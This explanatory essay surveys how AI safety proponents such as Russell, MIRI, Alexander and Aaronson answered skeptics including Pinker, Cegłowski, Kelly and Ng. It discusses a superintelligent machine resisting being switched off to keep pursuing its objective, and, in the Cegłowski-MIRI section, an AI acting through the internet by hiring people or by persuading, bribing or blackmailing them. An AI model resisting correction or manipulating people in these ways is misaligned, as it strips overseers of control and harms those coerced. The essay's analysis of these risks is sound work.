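# How AI safety proponents answered famous outside skeptics

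## The skeptics, the people who replied, and what was in dispute

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that advanced artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity or permanently take control of the future from humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended this idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Several well-known people from outside the field of AI safety have since dismissed it, including cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, web developer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski, *Wired* founding editor Kevin Kelly, and astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson.

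Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and author of the leading textbook on AI, answered the skeptics in a chapter of a book. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that has worked on the problem longer than almost anyone, answered several of them on its website. The blogger Scott Alexander and the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson replied on their own blogs. The argument has continued, and in June 2026 Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* was still recommending Cegłowski's 2016 talk.

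### The case for risk in its shortest form

Alexander summarized the basic case in a review of a 2025 book on the subject on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Nobody yet really knows how to give an AI system a specific goal. Developers have been adding a surface tendency to comply and trusting that the systems are too dumb for mistakes to matter. But the systems are getting smarter quickly, and at some point they may be smarter than people. Humans displaced chimpanzees and other animals by being smarter, so perhaps machines will one day displace humans. Bostrom sometimes compares humans with gorillas, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, noting that one primate dominates the planet while the other is close to annihilation.

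Alexander's summary doesn't explain why a mistake would be hard to undo. Russell does, in his October 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. AI researchers work within what he calls the standard model, in which people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. People cannot specify everything they care about, so the objective will be wrong somewhere. A very capable machine would then try to stop anyone from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off.

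The short version of the argument is that machines may surpass people, may have goals that nobody intended, and may resist correction. None of this requires a machine to be conscious, angry or evil. But each step is only a possibility, and the short version doesn't establish how likely the whole sequence is, which led to much of the later dispute.

### The terms

*Superintelligence* has no single agreed definition. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), writing about national security, use it to mean AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Here the bar is slightly lower, and the word means a machine that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks that matter for getting things done. This definition is about performance on tasks, so it does not assume that intelligence is a single substance that a machine could have more or less of. Pinker and Kelly both object to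 that assumption, but a defender of the risk does not have to make it.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. A *fixed objective* is a goal that designers write into a machine and that the machine pursues without doubting whether the goal is right. Russell wants to remove fixed objectives from the standard model.

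Two further ideas explain why proponents do not expect intelligence to bring good behavior with it. The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. Bostrom named it, and Russell traces the idea to David Hume. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals will have the same subgoals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Orthogonality alone implies only that a highly intelligent machine could have a pointless or harmful goal. Convergence explains why even an odd goal, such as making paper clips, could bring the machine into conflict with people.

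An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that capability rises very fast. Skeptics often treat this as the core of the argument, and often describe it in a stronger form than Bostrom did. Bostrom said that self-improvement is a useful subgoal for many goals, if it is feasible. He never said that every general intelligence will want to improve itself, as MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* notes.

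The last two terms describe ways to judge strange claims. To take the *inside view* is to judge a claim by its own arguments and mechanisms. To take the *outside view* is to ask how similar claims, or the people who make them, have fared. In his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), Cegłowski imagined robed strangers from a remote compound who come to the door with an ironclad case that a UFO is on its way. A householder taking the inside view would have to refute their case, while one taking the outside view would find the robes and the compound reason enough to close the door.

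### Who wrote what, and when

The main exchanges ran over eleven years:

- 2014: Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the book that Cegłowski and others set out to rebut.
- 29 October 2016: Cegłowski gave his talk, "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People", at Web Camp Zagreb.
- 13 January 2017: MIRI published a point-by-point reply to the talk.
- 2018: Pinker dismissed fears of an AI takeover in *Enlightenment Now*, his book on human progress.
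- October 2019: Russell published *Human Compatible*, with a chapter on the skeptics.
- 2020: Pinker and Russell debated the question on a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.
- June and July 2022: Pinker and Aaronson argued in writing on Aaronson's blog.
- 16 September 2025: Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

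Matthew Graves, who had just joined MIRI's staff, wrote its reply to Cegłowski, according to a MIRI newsletter on the Future of Life Institute's site. Alexander does not seem to have written a direct reply to the talk, though his name comes up so often in this dispute that it is easy to credit him with replies he did not write. Cegłowski treated him as an ally of sorts, drawing on his essay about "epistemic learned helplessness", the condition of someone who has been talked into so many crackpot theories that he stops trusting his own sense of a good argument.

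Scott Aaronson, rather than Scott Alexander, had the long written exchange with Pinker. The three of them and several others had been arguing by email about large language models, the kind of AI system that learns to predict text. Pinker wrote up his view and asked whether either Scott would post it. Aaronson (2022) published the essay with his own response and Pinker's rejoinder in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, and followed it in July with *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* In his essay, Pinker disagrees with Alexander by name about whether each larger model will avoid the blunders of the one before. But in the month that essay appeared, Alexander was answering the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in a post that Astral Codex Ten (2022) also released as a podcast episode. Alexander contributed to the wider dispute mostly through essays about general patterns of bad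 argument and reviews of the books by Russell and by Yudkowsky and Soares.

MIRI also answered critics who work on AI. *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies to the computer scientist Ernest Davis, and *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) answers a well-known deep learning researcher. Much of Russell's chapter also deals with AI researchers, among them Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Rodney Brooks. Outside skeptics are therefore hard to separate from insiders, and people in the field also defended several of the objections that the public knows from Pinker or Kelly.

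The skeptics held different positions, so a reply that answered one might not answer another. Pinker told Aaronson that he thinks the concept of general intelligence is meaningless, and Kelly holds a similar view of "smarter than humans". If they are right, there is no coherent danger to discuss. Cegłowski conceded far more. He set out six premises behind Bostrom's argument and treated several as easy to accept, including that the brain is ordinary matter and that no law caps intelligence at the human level. He objected to the later steps, where a machine rapidly rewrites itself and pursues one simple goal at everyone's expense. He also thought that worrying about this was bad for the people who did it and distracted them from surveillance and other harms already under way.

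### The weak claim and the strong claim

The people who replied also defended different claims. Russell wrote that he had yet to see a reasonable objection to the view that "poorly designed superintelligent machines would present a serious risk to humanity". Reviewing *Human Compatible* on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, Alexander called this "a much weaker proposition" than the ones Bostrom focused on. On Alexander's reading, Russell needs to assume only that technology keeps advancing, that machines at some point become smarter than people, and that maybe this is worth worrying about. Russell's argument does not require a sudden leap in capability or swarms of nanobots. The *weak claim* is that badly designed superintelligent machines would be a serious risk and deserve work now.

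The *strong claim* is that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would very probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares leave out the "very probably". *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on their book's website, states that if any group anywhere builds such a system with anything remotely like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. The organizers add that they are not exaggerating. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes much the same claim, but with a "probably".

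Alexander's review of the book shows roughly how far apart the two are. Most people in AI safety, himself included, see some chance of catastrophe, which he puts at "5 or 15 or 30 percent". MIRI's figure seems to him to be around 95 to 99 percent, though he says the institute is cagey about it. A weak claim is therefore less demanding, but it can still be alarming, since few people would board a plane with a 5 percent chance of crashing.

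The two claims also lead to different politics. Russell concludes that researchers should replace the fixed objective with something safer and continue their work. His chapter on the debate ends with a joke from Alexander's blog: skeptics think a couple of bright people should start on the preliminaries but nobody should panic or ban AI research, while believers think nobody should panic or ban AI research but a couple of bright people should start on the preliminaries. The joke fits the weak claim but not the strong one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which starts from Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis, proposes caps on the computing power used to train AI, international tracking of AI chips, and legal bans on some research. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that such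 proposals can't be neatly separated from the specific beliefs behind them. A reader persuaded by Russell would still need several more arguments to support that treaty.

This is why it matters which claim a reply defends. Cegłowski objected in 2016 that AI was succeeding by pouring data into fairly simple neural networks, which left a machine no obvious part of itself to keep tweaking until it became a god. MIRI replied that this may be true, but that the case for starting work early does not depend on smarter-than-human machines being close. That reply defends the weak claim well but does much less for the strong one. If machines improve slowly, people have more time to see mistakes and fix them, and near-certain extinction requires nearly all of those fixes to fail.

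Aaronson's main reply to Pinker has a similar limit. He asked Pinker to imagine a machine that thinks like Einstein but a thousand times faster, and argued that anyone would call it superintelligent. If that argument works, it refutes the charge that the word is meaningless. But Aaronson pointed out that someone could accept the argument and still think such a machine unlikely for millennia.

Skeptics have also argued against claims their opponents did not make. According to MIRI, Davis attacked Bostrom for thinking that intelligence could be infinite, that it could confer omnipotence, and that building a generally intelligent machine would be easy. Bostrom had claimed none of these. Refuting the most extreme version of an argument does not refute the modest version, which most of the people replying hold.

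### Verdicts and kinds of evidence

Three verdicts follow from the distinction. An objection is *answered* if it fails. It is *partly answered* if it fails against the weak claim only, or if it fails in one form and survives in another. For example, an argument may fail to prove that disaster is impossible but still be a decent reason to think disaster less likely. An objection is *unanswered* if it stands. None of these verdicts settles whether AI will kill anyone, because a bad objection can have a true conclusion, and refuting every objection on record would not prove that AI is dangerous.

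The replies rest on different kinds of evidence. Analogies, such as Alexander's chimpanzees, can show that an objection would also rule out things known to be true, but they are a poor basis for estimating probabilities. Arguments from track record look at how often predictions of doom, or confident dismissals of it, have come true. Formal theory can show what an idealized agent would do, but someone must then judge how closely real systems resemble it. Controlled experiments and observations of deployed systems concern actual machines, though none that fits the definition of superintelligence given above. Forecasts and surveys record what informed people expect, which is evidence about the danger only to the extent that those people are good judges of it.

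In 2016 Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but impossible to test by experiment with the technology of the day. MIRI's reply did not really deny this. It called the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI "a huge problem", and argued that some subjects force people to rely on theory, as aircraft designers do when a failed test may kill the pilot. By 2022 Aaronson was more hopeful. He thought the philosophical questions might drag on, but the engineering ones would become much clearer by the end of the decade, as developers scaled up their language models and everyone found out what the models could do. Researchers have since tested language models in staged situations where someone is about to shut them down, which nobody could have done when Cegłowski spoke in Zagreb.

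## Replies by analogy: Stuart Russell's catalogue of dismissals

Chapter 6 of *Human Compatible*, "The Not-So-Great AI Debate", goes through more than a dozen ways of dismissing the problem. Russell sorts them into denial (the problem isn't real), deflection (it is real, but nobody should work on it) and instant solutions (why not just switch the machine off?). His October 2019 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum covers much of the same material in a few pages.

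In most of his replies, Russell applies a skeptic's reasoning to something familiar, such as an asteroid or a chimpanzee, and gets a ridiculous result. Alexander, reviewing the book on Slate Star Codex, calls this the "proving too much" technique and credits Russell with "master-level competence" at it. An argument proves too much if it would also prove things everyone knows are false.

### What a counterexample can do

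Russell has heard AI researchers argue that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, so nobody needs to worry about superhuman AI. Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The same reasoning would prove that no virus can cause a deadly pandemic, since cold viruses infect nearly everyone and kill very few.

Such a counterexample can't establish more than that. Superhuman AI might still be harmless for some reason that has nothing to do with calculators. A skeptic can also retreat from "it cannot happen" to "it probably won't", which a single contrary case does little to weaken, because improbable things sometimes happen. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe requires other evidence.

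Counterexamples are more effective against sweeping generalizations than against qualified claims. One well-informed person who worries about AI disproves the statement that only ignorant people do.

Written out as premise and conclusion, the main dismissals and the replies to them look like this:

| Premise | Conclusion | Counterexample or reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and never took over | Superhuman AI is no worry | Arithmetic isn't intelligence and gives a calculator no means of taking over | Answered |
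| Horses are stronger than people, and nobody proves that horses are safe | Nobody needs to prove that AI is safe | Strength gives a horse no means of taking over | Answered |
| No machine has ever killed millions of people | It cannot happen | Everything that happens has a first time | Answered |
| Nothing physical can be infinite, including intelligence | Fears of superintelligence are overblown | A machine can be dangerous without being infinite | Answered |
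| Nobody worries about black holes appearing near Earth | Nobody should worry about superintelligence | People would worry if most physicists were trying to make one | Answered |
| Intelligence has many dimensions (Kelly) | "Smarter than humans" is meaningless | Chimpanzees probably beat humans at short-term memory, yet humans decide whether chimpanzees survive | Answered |
| Superhuman robots are probably not possible (AI100) | There is nothing to prepare for | Cancer researchers might as well announce that they always knew there would be no cure | Answered |
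| Superintelligence is as remote as overpopulation on Mars (Ng) | Worrying now is pointless | Nobody would ignore an asteroid due in fifty years | Partly answered |
| New technology always frightens people who don't understand it (Etzioni) | Fear of AI is ignorance or Luddism | Turing, Wiener and Minsky all raised concerns | Answered |
| AI will save lives (Zuckerberg, Etzioni) | People who talk about its risks are against those benefits | Nuclear safety engineers aren't against electricity | Partly answered |
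| Nobody can control research | Discussing the risks is futile | Biologists have restrained research on altering human heredity | Partly answered |

### The remarks without names

The remarks about calculators, horses, killer machines, infinity and black holes all appear in *Human Compatible* under the heading "Instantly regrettable remarks". Russell does not name the people who made them and says only that all are well-known AI researchers. His explanation is that a threat to one's life's work can lead an intelligent person to say things they would later want to take back.

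The premise that machines have never killed millions of people is false as stated, because cars have, though the speaker presumably meant machines acting on their own. *Human Compatible* doesn't challenge the premise and replies that there is a first time for everything. That reply refutes the claim that such deaths cannot happen, but not the more sensible view that a long record without them is some reason for calm.

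Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, gives a rough idea of how much reassurance the safety record justifies. After n safe years, the chance of another m safe years is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Counting 250 years of industrial machinery and looking 50 years ahead gives 251/301, or about 83 percent, which leaves a hardly comforting 17 percent chance of disaster. This estimate is unreliable because it depends on where the count starts. Counting only the 80 or so years since the first electronic computers raises the chance of disaster to about 38 percent. The rule also assumes that the future will resemble the past, but the worry is about a kind of machine that has never existed. The clean record is therefore some evidence of safety, but its weight depends on how much a superintelligent machine would resemble past machines such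 as looms and cars.

The remark about infinity is aimed at something Bostrom never claimed, as MIRI pointed out to Ernest Davis. But the skeptics had some basis for it. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (May 2015) lists eminent researchers who took the danger seriously, and quotes a newspaper that described one of them, the computer scientist David McAllester, as believing that machines could become "infinitely intelligent". The phrase may be the reporter's. The risk doesn't require infinite intelligence, and *Human Compatible* adds that physics allows computers billions of times more powerful than a human brain, which would be enough.

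Russell's reply about black holes is the most interesting of the five because it bears a little on likelihood. A black hole is unlikely to form near Earth partly because nobody is trying to make one, whereas many well-funded people are trying to make superintelligent machines. Their effort doesn't guarantee success, but it removes one of the usual reasons for ignoring a far-fetched danger.

### Whether a machine can be smarter than people

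Kevin Kelly's argument is better than any of those, and Russell accepts the first half of it. He agrees that it is meaningless to compare the intelligence of Google's search engine with that of AlphaGo, the program that became world champion at the board game Go. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless too. Russell replies that, by this reasoning, nobody could say humans are smarter than chimpanzees, which probably have better short-term memory, and that this would not help the chimpanzees.

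Present-day AI fits Kelly's premise well, since a machine can be far better than nearly everyone at one task and worse than a schoolchild at another. Stark Insider (2026), summarizing Stanford's annual AI Index, reports that models able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad read an analog clock correctly only 50.1 percent of the time. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, still failed about one task in three on a test of general computer use, though their success rate had risen from 12 percent to roughly 66 percent.

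This shows a limit of the chimpanzee reply, though it doesn't rescue Kelly's conclusion. Humans dominate chimpanzees because they are ahead in the abilities that decide such contests, and short-term memory turned out not to be one of them. The analogy doesn't show which abilities would decide a contest between people and machines, or when a machine will have them. Someone who thinks today's uneven systems lack an essential ability may be right about those systems.

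Another dismissal is that superhuman machines can't exist. The first major report from AI100, a long-running Stanford project that studies the effects of AI, stated in 2016 that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell said he was astonished that AI researchers would say this about their own field, and compared them to cancer biologists who announce that they've always known there would never be a cure. He found no argument or evidence for the claim in the report. *Human Compatible* adds that Lord Rutherford was confident nobody could extract atomic energy, but Leo Szilard worked out the nuclear chain reaction in 1933.

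Russell makes the claim somewhat stronger than it was. The AI100 report qualified it with "probably", but he describes the report as holding that human-level or superhuman AI is impossible. A "race of superhuman robots" is also a more fanciful idea than a program that outperforms people at office work. Rutherford's mistake doesn't prove much, because experts have also rightly called things impossible, such as perpetual motion, and the analogy doesn't help tell which kind of case this is.

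Russell's positive reasons are more persuasive. He told the World Economic Forum that once a machine reaches human level on a task, it usually isn't hard to go further, because machines have large advantages in speed, bandwidth and memory. Test results since 2016 support him. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026), models now beat human baselines on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) mentions that the index behind these results was conceived within AI100. A notice of the third AI100 report on the page of Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) describes a technology that has "outrun both expectations and governance". High exam scores are far from superintelligence, but they would be surprising if human ability were near a ceiling.

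### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, a former Stanford professor and leading expert on machine learning, said that worrying about superintelligence is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He later changed the example to Alpha Centauri. The comparison implies that the problem is very far off and may never arise.

Russell answers the claim that it is too soon to worry about AI risk with an analogy to an asteroid. If astronomers detected a large asteroid that would hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a defense, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take. When to start depends on how long the preparation takes as well as when the danger arrives. Russell points out in *Human Compatible* that NASA already works on asteroid defense, although it knows of no asteroid that poses a significant risk over the next hundred years.

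Russell answers the second thought by changing the comparison. Nobody is spending much on moving billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are putting huge resources into more capable AI. He says a fairer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without working out what the settlers would breathe. In the book he also takes Ng literally. Mars can support no human beings, so a single astronaut would overpopulate it, and the groups now planning to send people there worry about this problem and are developing life-support systems.

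These arguments show that human-level AI being far off would not be a reason to delay work on its risks. People who worry about those risks also don't all expect human-level AI soon. Slate Star Codex noted in 2015 that Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's outgoing director, both expected it later than the researchers in a survey Bostrom had helped to run. Discussing another survey of AI researchers, Slate Star Codex observed that expecting AI soon and thinking it dangerous are only modestly correlated.

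But the asteroid analogy makes the problem look more tractable than it was. Astronomers who have found an asteroid know that it is coming and roughly what they would have to push. When Ng made his remark, nobody knew how a superintelligent machine would work, and a reasonable skeptic could doubt whether research done that early would be useful. McAllester, who was on Alexander's list of worried researchers, held a mild version of this view. He expected the early stages of general AI to be safe and to provide a test bed for safer designs, leaving time to think about the dangerous stages later. The asteroid analogy has no equivalent of those safe early stages.

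So a version of Ng's objection survives, that the work will go better once there is something to work on. That is a reason to pace the effort, but a poor reason to make none. It fails against the weak claim in particular, because even a modest chance of serious danger justifies some preparation. Analogies can't settle whether Ng was right about the timing, which is a question for forecasts.

### Luddites, and people who are against electricity

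Several of the dismissals are about the people who worry rather than the machines. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, said that every new technology has frightened people, from the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms to those who now fear killer robots. When people don't know what a technology will do to them, he said, their "fearful minds fill in the details". In 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse".

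Russell replies by listing worried people who clearly understood computers, including Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good, a colleague of Turing's who first described an intelligence explosion. In *Human Compatible* he also criticizes a Popular Science article, "Bill Gates Fears AI, but AI Researchers Know Better". Its author had interviewed four AI researchers, and all four had said that the long-term safety of AI was an important issue.

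This list of distinguished worriers is a conclusive reply to "only ignorant people worry", but Etzioni's claim was slightly different. He blamed the fear on not knowing how a technology will affect people's livelihoods and their sense of themselves, and Turing didn't know that either. Russell gives a better answer when he calls the charge ad hominem, an attack on the person in place of the argument, because explaining why somebody is afraid doesn't show that there is nothing to be afraid of. He adds that nobody would call nuclear engineers Luddites for saying that a fission reaction needs controlling. The list also doesn't answer the outside-view argument in Etzioni's remark, that people have panicked about every technology and have usually been wrong.

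The other complaint about people who worry about AI is that they ignore its potential benefits. Etzioni mentioned fewer medical errors and car accidents. Mark Zuckerberg, in a public quarrel with Elon Musk, said that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis. Russell replies that if AI had no benefits, nobody would be building it and there would be no danger to discuss. And if the risks come true, the benefits won't arrive. His evidence is what happened to nuclear power after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Italy abandoned nuclear power in 1990, and between 1991 and 2010 the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl.

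A reader who thinks the public overreacted to those accidents can turn this analogy around, arguing that fear cost people the benefits of nuclear power and that there should be less fear about AI. The AI100 report similarly warned that if society approached AI mainly with fear and suspicion, the resulting missteps would slow its development or drive it underground, and would hold up safety work too. *Human Compatible* treats this as a request for silence and replies that if no one knew about the risks, no one would pay for research on reducing them. The book gives a similar answer to Pinker's more cheerful view that the safety culture of advanced societies will deal with the problem. This is a good reply to people who want the subject dropped, but people who merely think the fear is out of proportion can accept it and still think so.

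Zuckerberg's charge is unfair to Russell, who wants people to keep building AI, but on a different foundation. It is closer to the truth about those who want nobody to build superintelligence. They do have to weigh the cures and safer roads that a delay might postpone.

### Whether Russell chose weak opponents

Russell's remark that he had yet to see a reasonable objection is about a carefully worded claim, which covers only the risk from badly designed superintelligent machines. The claim assumes the two things skeptics most often doubt, that anyone will build superintelligence and that its designers will do the job badly, so a skeptic who doubts either can still accept it. To reject it, a skeptic has to believe that even a badly designed superintelligence would be fairly safe, and few people do. Brooks comes nearest, since he thinks a machine clever enough to subvert human society would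 have to understand the harm it was doing. Russell replies that a machine could understand a harm without minding it. His remark is probably correct, but it doesn't show that the skeptics' usual doubts are unreasonable.

Russell asks more of skeptics at the end of the article. He writes that they have failed to explain why superintelligent systems "will necessarily remain under human control", and haven't even tried to explain why nobody will ever develop such systems. Only someone who thinks the risk is zero has to explain either. Russell can fairly say that he is addressing people who call the risk negligible, and that "negligible" is a strong word for the possible loss of human control over the future. But his demand and most of his counterexamples would not apply to a skeptic who put the chance at a few percent.

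In *Human Compatible*, Russell treats some reasonable objections with more respect than the ones in his list. He allows that improvements in machine intelligence might get harder and harder to make, so that an intelligence explosion would fizzle out, and he says there is no obvious way to prove otherwise. He also finds "useful clues" in what Brooks and Pinker say about machines that understand people and harm them anyway. He admits that it does seem stupid for a machine to ignore obvious signs of human displeasure.

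Without names, readers can't check whether Russell was fair, because they can't look up the calculator remark to see if the speaker went on to say something better. There is some reason for suspicion, since Alexander found in a 2015 Slate Star Codex post that the best-known skeptics sounded much less dismissive at length than they did in headlines. Yann LeCun had called talk of the singularity science fiction, but when asked to clarify, he said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, people still needed to think about it and "design precautionary measures". Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom headlines presented as unworried, told NPR that the stakes justified time and effort even if the chance was small. These fuller statements support Russell's weak claim, since both men more or less concede it, but they also suggest that a collection of one-liners is a poor guide to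 what the better skeptics thought.

Russell's choice of quotations makes more sense given his audience. Most of the people he quotes are AI researchers or run companies that employ them, and he finishes by telling the AI community to own the risks and work on them. He was trying to embarrass his colleagues into taking up the problem, and their worst remarks served that purpose best. As a result, the chapter answers few outside skeptics by name, apart from Kelly and Pinker. He and Pinker also spent about forty minutes of a Future of Life Institute podcast discussing whether superintelligent AI is an existential threat.

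### Alexander's review and the joke from 2015

Alexander thought most of the targets deserved the criticism. He wrote on Slate Star Codex that Russell's claim was so modest that people had to strain to find arguments against it. He thought Russell was very good at common sense, which Muehlhauser had defined as applying the good intuitions one has developed on easy questions to hard ones. His one complaint about the chapter was that it didn't mention *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*. *Supersized Machines* is a spoof that uses the standard arguments against smarter-than-human machines to prove that no machine can be larger than a human.

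Alexander also valued the book because Russell was a leading computer scientist, whereas Bostrom was a philosopher. Russell said that the danger was real, and he did so in a book that Alexander could imagine his mother reading without alarm. Alexander opened his review with Clarke's First Law, which holds that when a distinguished elderly scientist calls something possible he is almost certainly right, and added that he was only half joking. This is an appeal to authority, as was the "we're the experts" argument that Russell had just rebutted. It is a legitimate reply to people who say that no real expert worries, but one expert's authority is slight evidence about how large the danger is.

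Alexander had doubts about the chapter on present-day misuse of AI. The press had predicted that deepfakes, realistic fake videos, would destroy the idea of truth, but after a couple of years the worst result he could see was teenagers making pornography. He also thought the press had exaggerated algorithmic bias. He cited studies finding that social media use didn't increase support for right-wing populism and that YouTube's recommendations didn't radicalize viewers, though he warned that some of this research was correlational and that older versions of YouTube's system might have been worse. He said only a careful reader would see that Russell knew most of this. He thought that if the people worried about superintelligence joined every smaller panic about AI, the public might stop listening before the warning that mattered.

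Alexander's doubts bear directly on Russell's case against the skeptics. The IEEE Spectrum article opens with social-media algorithms that, according to Russell, manipulate people's preferences to get more clicks, "with disastrous consequences for democratic systems". This is the article's main example of a real AI system doing harm by pursuing the wrong objective, and the rest is mostly analogy. If the studies Alexander cites are right, Russell overstates his best real-world example.

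Alexander ended his discussion of the chapter by quoting its closing passage, on how skeptics and believers want nearly the same thing, and joked that he "couldn't have put it better" himself. The passage was his own, from his May 2015 post. Krakovna (2015) quoted it and credited him in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* on 24 May of that year.

Alexander's description of the debate was fair in 2015. In his Slate Star Codex post that year, he said skeptics kept saying that human-level AI was nowhere near and that anyone demanding bans on AI research was an idiot. He fully agreed with both points, and said the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. Ten years later, Yudkowsky and Soares were arguing for a halt, and the treaty proposal that starts from their thesis would ban some research by law, which both sides had opposed.

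In *Human Compatible*, Russell had earlier considered such bans in reply to the objection that nobody can control research. Biologists paused some genetic experiments in the 1970s, and more than fifty countries later prohibited heritable changes to human genes. Russell thought the lesson for AI was mixed. Editing human embryos is easy to identify, needs specialized equipment and falls within a branch of medicine that governments already regulate, but he saw nothing similar in general-purpose AI. In 2019 he wrote that no one had yet come up with a plausible form for a regulation to curtail AI research. The treaty targets chips as the specialized equipment to control.

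The joke still suits people who hold the weak claim, as long as they think there is plenty of time. At a 2018 workshop, Russell's center at Berkeley asked participants what they would do if they knew for certain that superintelligence was less than a decade away. In *Human Compatible*, Russell writes that he would persuade developers to hold off on machines that choose their own actions in the world, and to build systems that only answer questions.

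## A point-by-point exchange: Maciej Cegłowski's talk and MIRI's answer

Russell mostly answered one-line dismissals. Cegłowski's talk is a harder test of the case for AI risk. He first set out the argument and then gave about twenty reasons to doubt it, and MIRI replied to all of them.

Cegłowski opened with the summer of 1945, when physicists asked whether the first atomic test could set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, and the physicists needed to know whether the reaction would sustain itself. They calculated a good margin of safety. According to the text on Idle Words, Cegłowski's website, they could trust the result because the laws involved were "straightforward and fairly well understood". Later in the talk he compared the modern understanding of the mind to seventeenth-century alchemy, a comparison that suggests nobody could do a similar calculation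 for a runaway machine.

### The six premises

Cegłowski thought Bostrom's argument needed six premises:

1. Thinking minds exist, so minds are possible.
2. The brain is ordinary matter, and a good enough technology could copy it.
3. Many kinds of mind are possible, and humans are not at the ceiling. Evolution stopped at the cheetah, but people went on to build motorcycles.
4. Computers can still get much smaller and faster.
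5. A machine mind would work at the speed of electronics, so it could redesign itself without years of schooling.
6. Whatever its goals, a machine would want to improve itself, over and over.

Cegłowski mostly accepted the first four premises. To mock the last two, he described a robot that engineers build to tell jokes. It gets good enough to help redesign itself, spends a weekend improving, and by Monday is so funny that everyone who talks to it dies laughing. He said he wanted to vaccinate the audience against the argument.

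MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) credits the reply to Matthew Graves, but the author page on MIRI's website now lists it under Matthew Gray. They are almost certainly the same person. The page's address contains the handle "vaniver", which Graves gives as his online name in *User:Vaniver*, his profile on the wiki of the forum LessWrong, where he also says he writes for MIRI.

### Cats and emus

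Cegłowski said that Stephen Hawking knew a lot about cats but couldn't have persuaded one to get into a carrier. A new AI on a server would be in much the same position, he argued, because it would have no body and could only use words to get what it wanted. Einstein, who was able-bodied, would also have struggled to get a cat into a carrier. Even groups of people can lose to less intelligent animals. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to massacre emus, but the emus scattered and survived.

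"In the modern economy, an internet connection is enough," Graves replied. Software can already trade shares, hire freelancers and rent computers, and a program that needed a cat in a carrier could pay someone on TaskRabbit to put it there. People are also easier to move than cats, because a stranger can persuade, bribe or blackmail them by text. In response to the emu example, MIRI argued that repeated encounters favor the cleverer side. People used to fight rats with clubs, and now they use poison and birth control. Scientists can also release male mosquitoes with a gene that makes them father only sons, until too few females remain to sustain the species.

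The TaskRabbit answer fully addresses the example of Hawking's cat. The answer about emus only partly addresses the objection because it changes the time scale. The soldiers lost one campaign, whereas people needed centuries of accumulated tools to get the better of rats. A cleverer opponent may do badly at first and still win in the end. The emu example therefore doesn't show that superintelligence would be harmless, but it is slight evidence against stories in which a new machine defeats everyone at its first attempt.

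### Paper clips, poetry and a lazy roommate

Cegłowski also doubted that a clever machine would pursue one simple goal. He said complex minds probably have complex motives, and that a paper clip maximizer would likely spend its time writing poems about paper clips or arguing about them on Reddit.

Graves offered the example of a corporation that tries to maximize its net present value, a simple goal that leads to a great deal of complicated planning. A machine that ranks its plans by the number of paper clips they would produce will choose a factory over a poem, however well somebody argues for the poem. This shows that such a machine is possible, which is all the orthogonality thesis requires, but Cegłowski's claim was about what is likely. The corporation is also an awkward example, because people with complicated motives run it, and they don't always put its value first. Graves's better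 reply was that complex goals need not be humane, since a machine with complicated motives could still treat people badly, as people often do.

Cegłowski described a roommate who was the smartest person he had ever met, but who only lay around and played World of Warcraft between bong rips. Graves conceded in MIRI's reply that "humans aren't maximizers" and took this as a hint that designers could give advanced machines limited tasks. But he expected this to take work, because customers want systems that solve more problems. He also thought that maximizing is easier to specify than laziness, since game theory, economics and AI all describe agents that maximize something.

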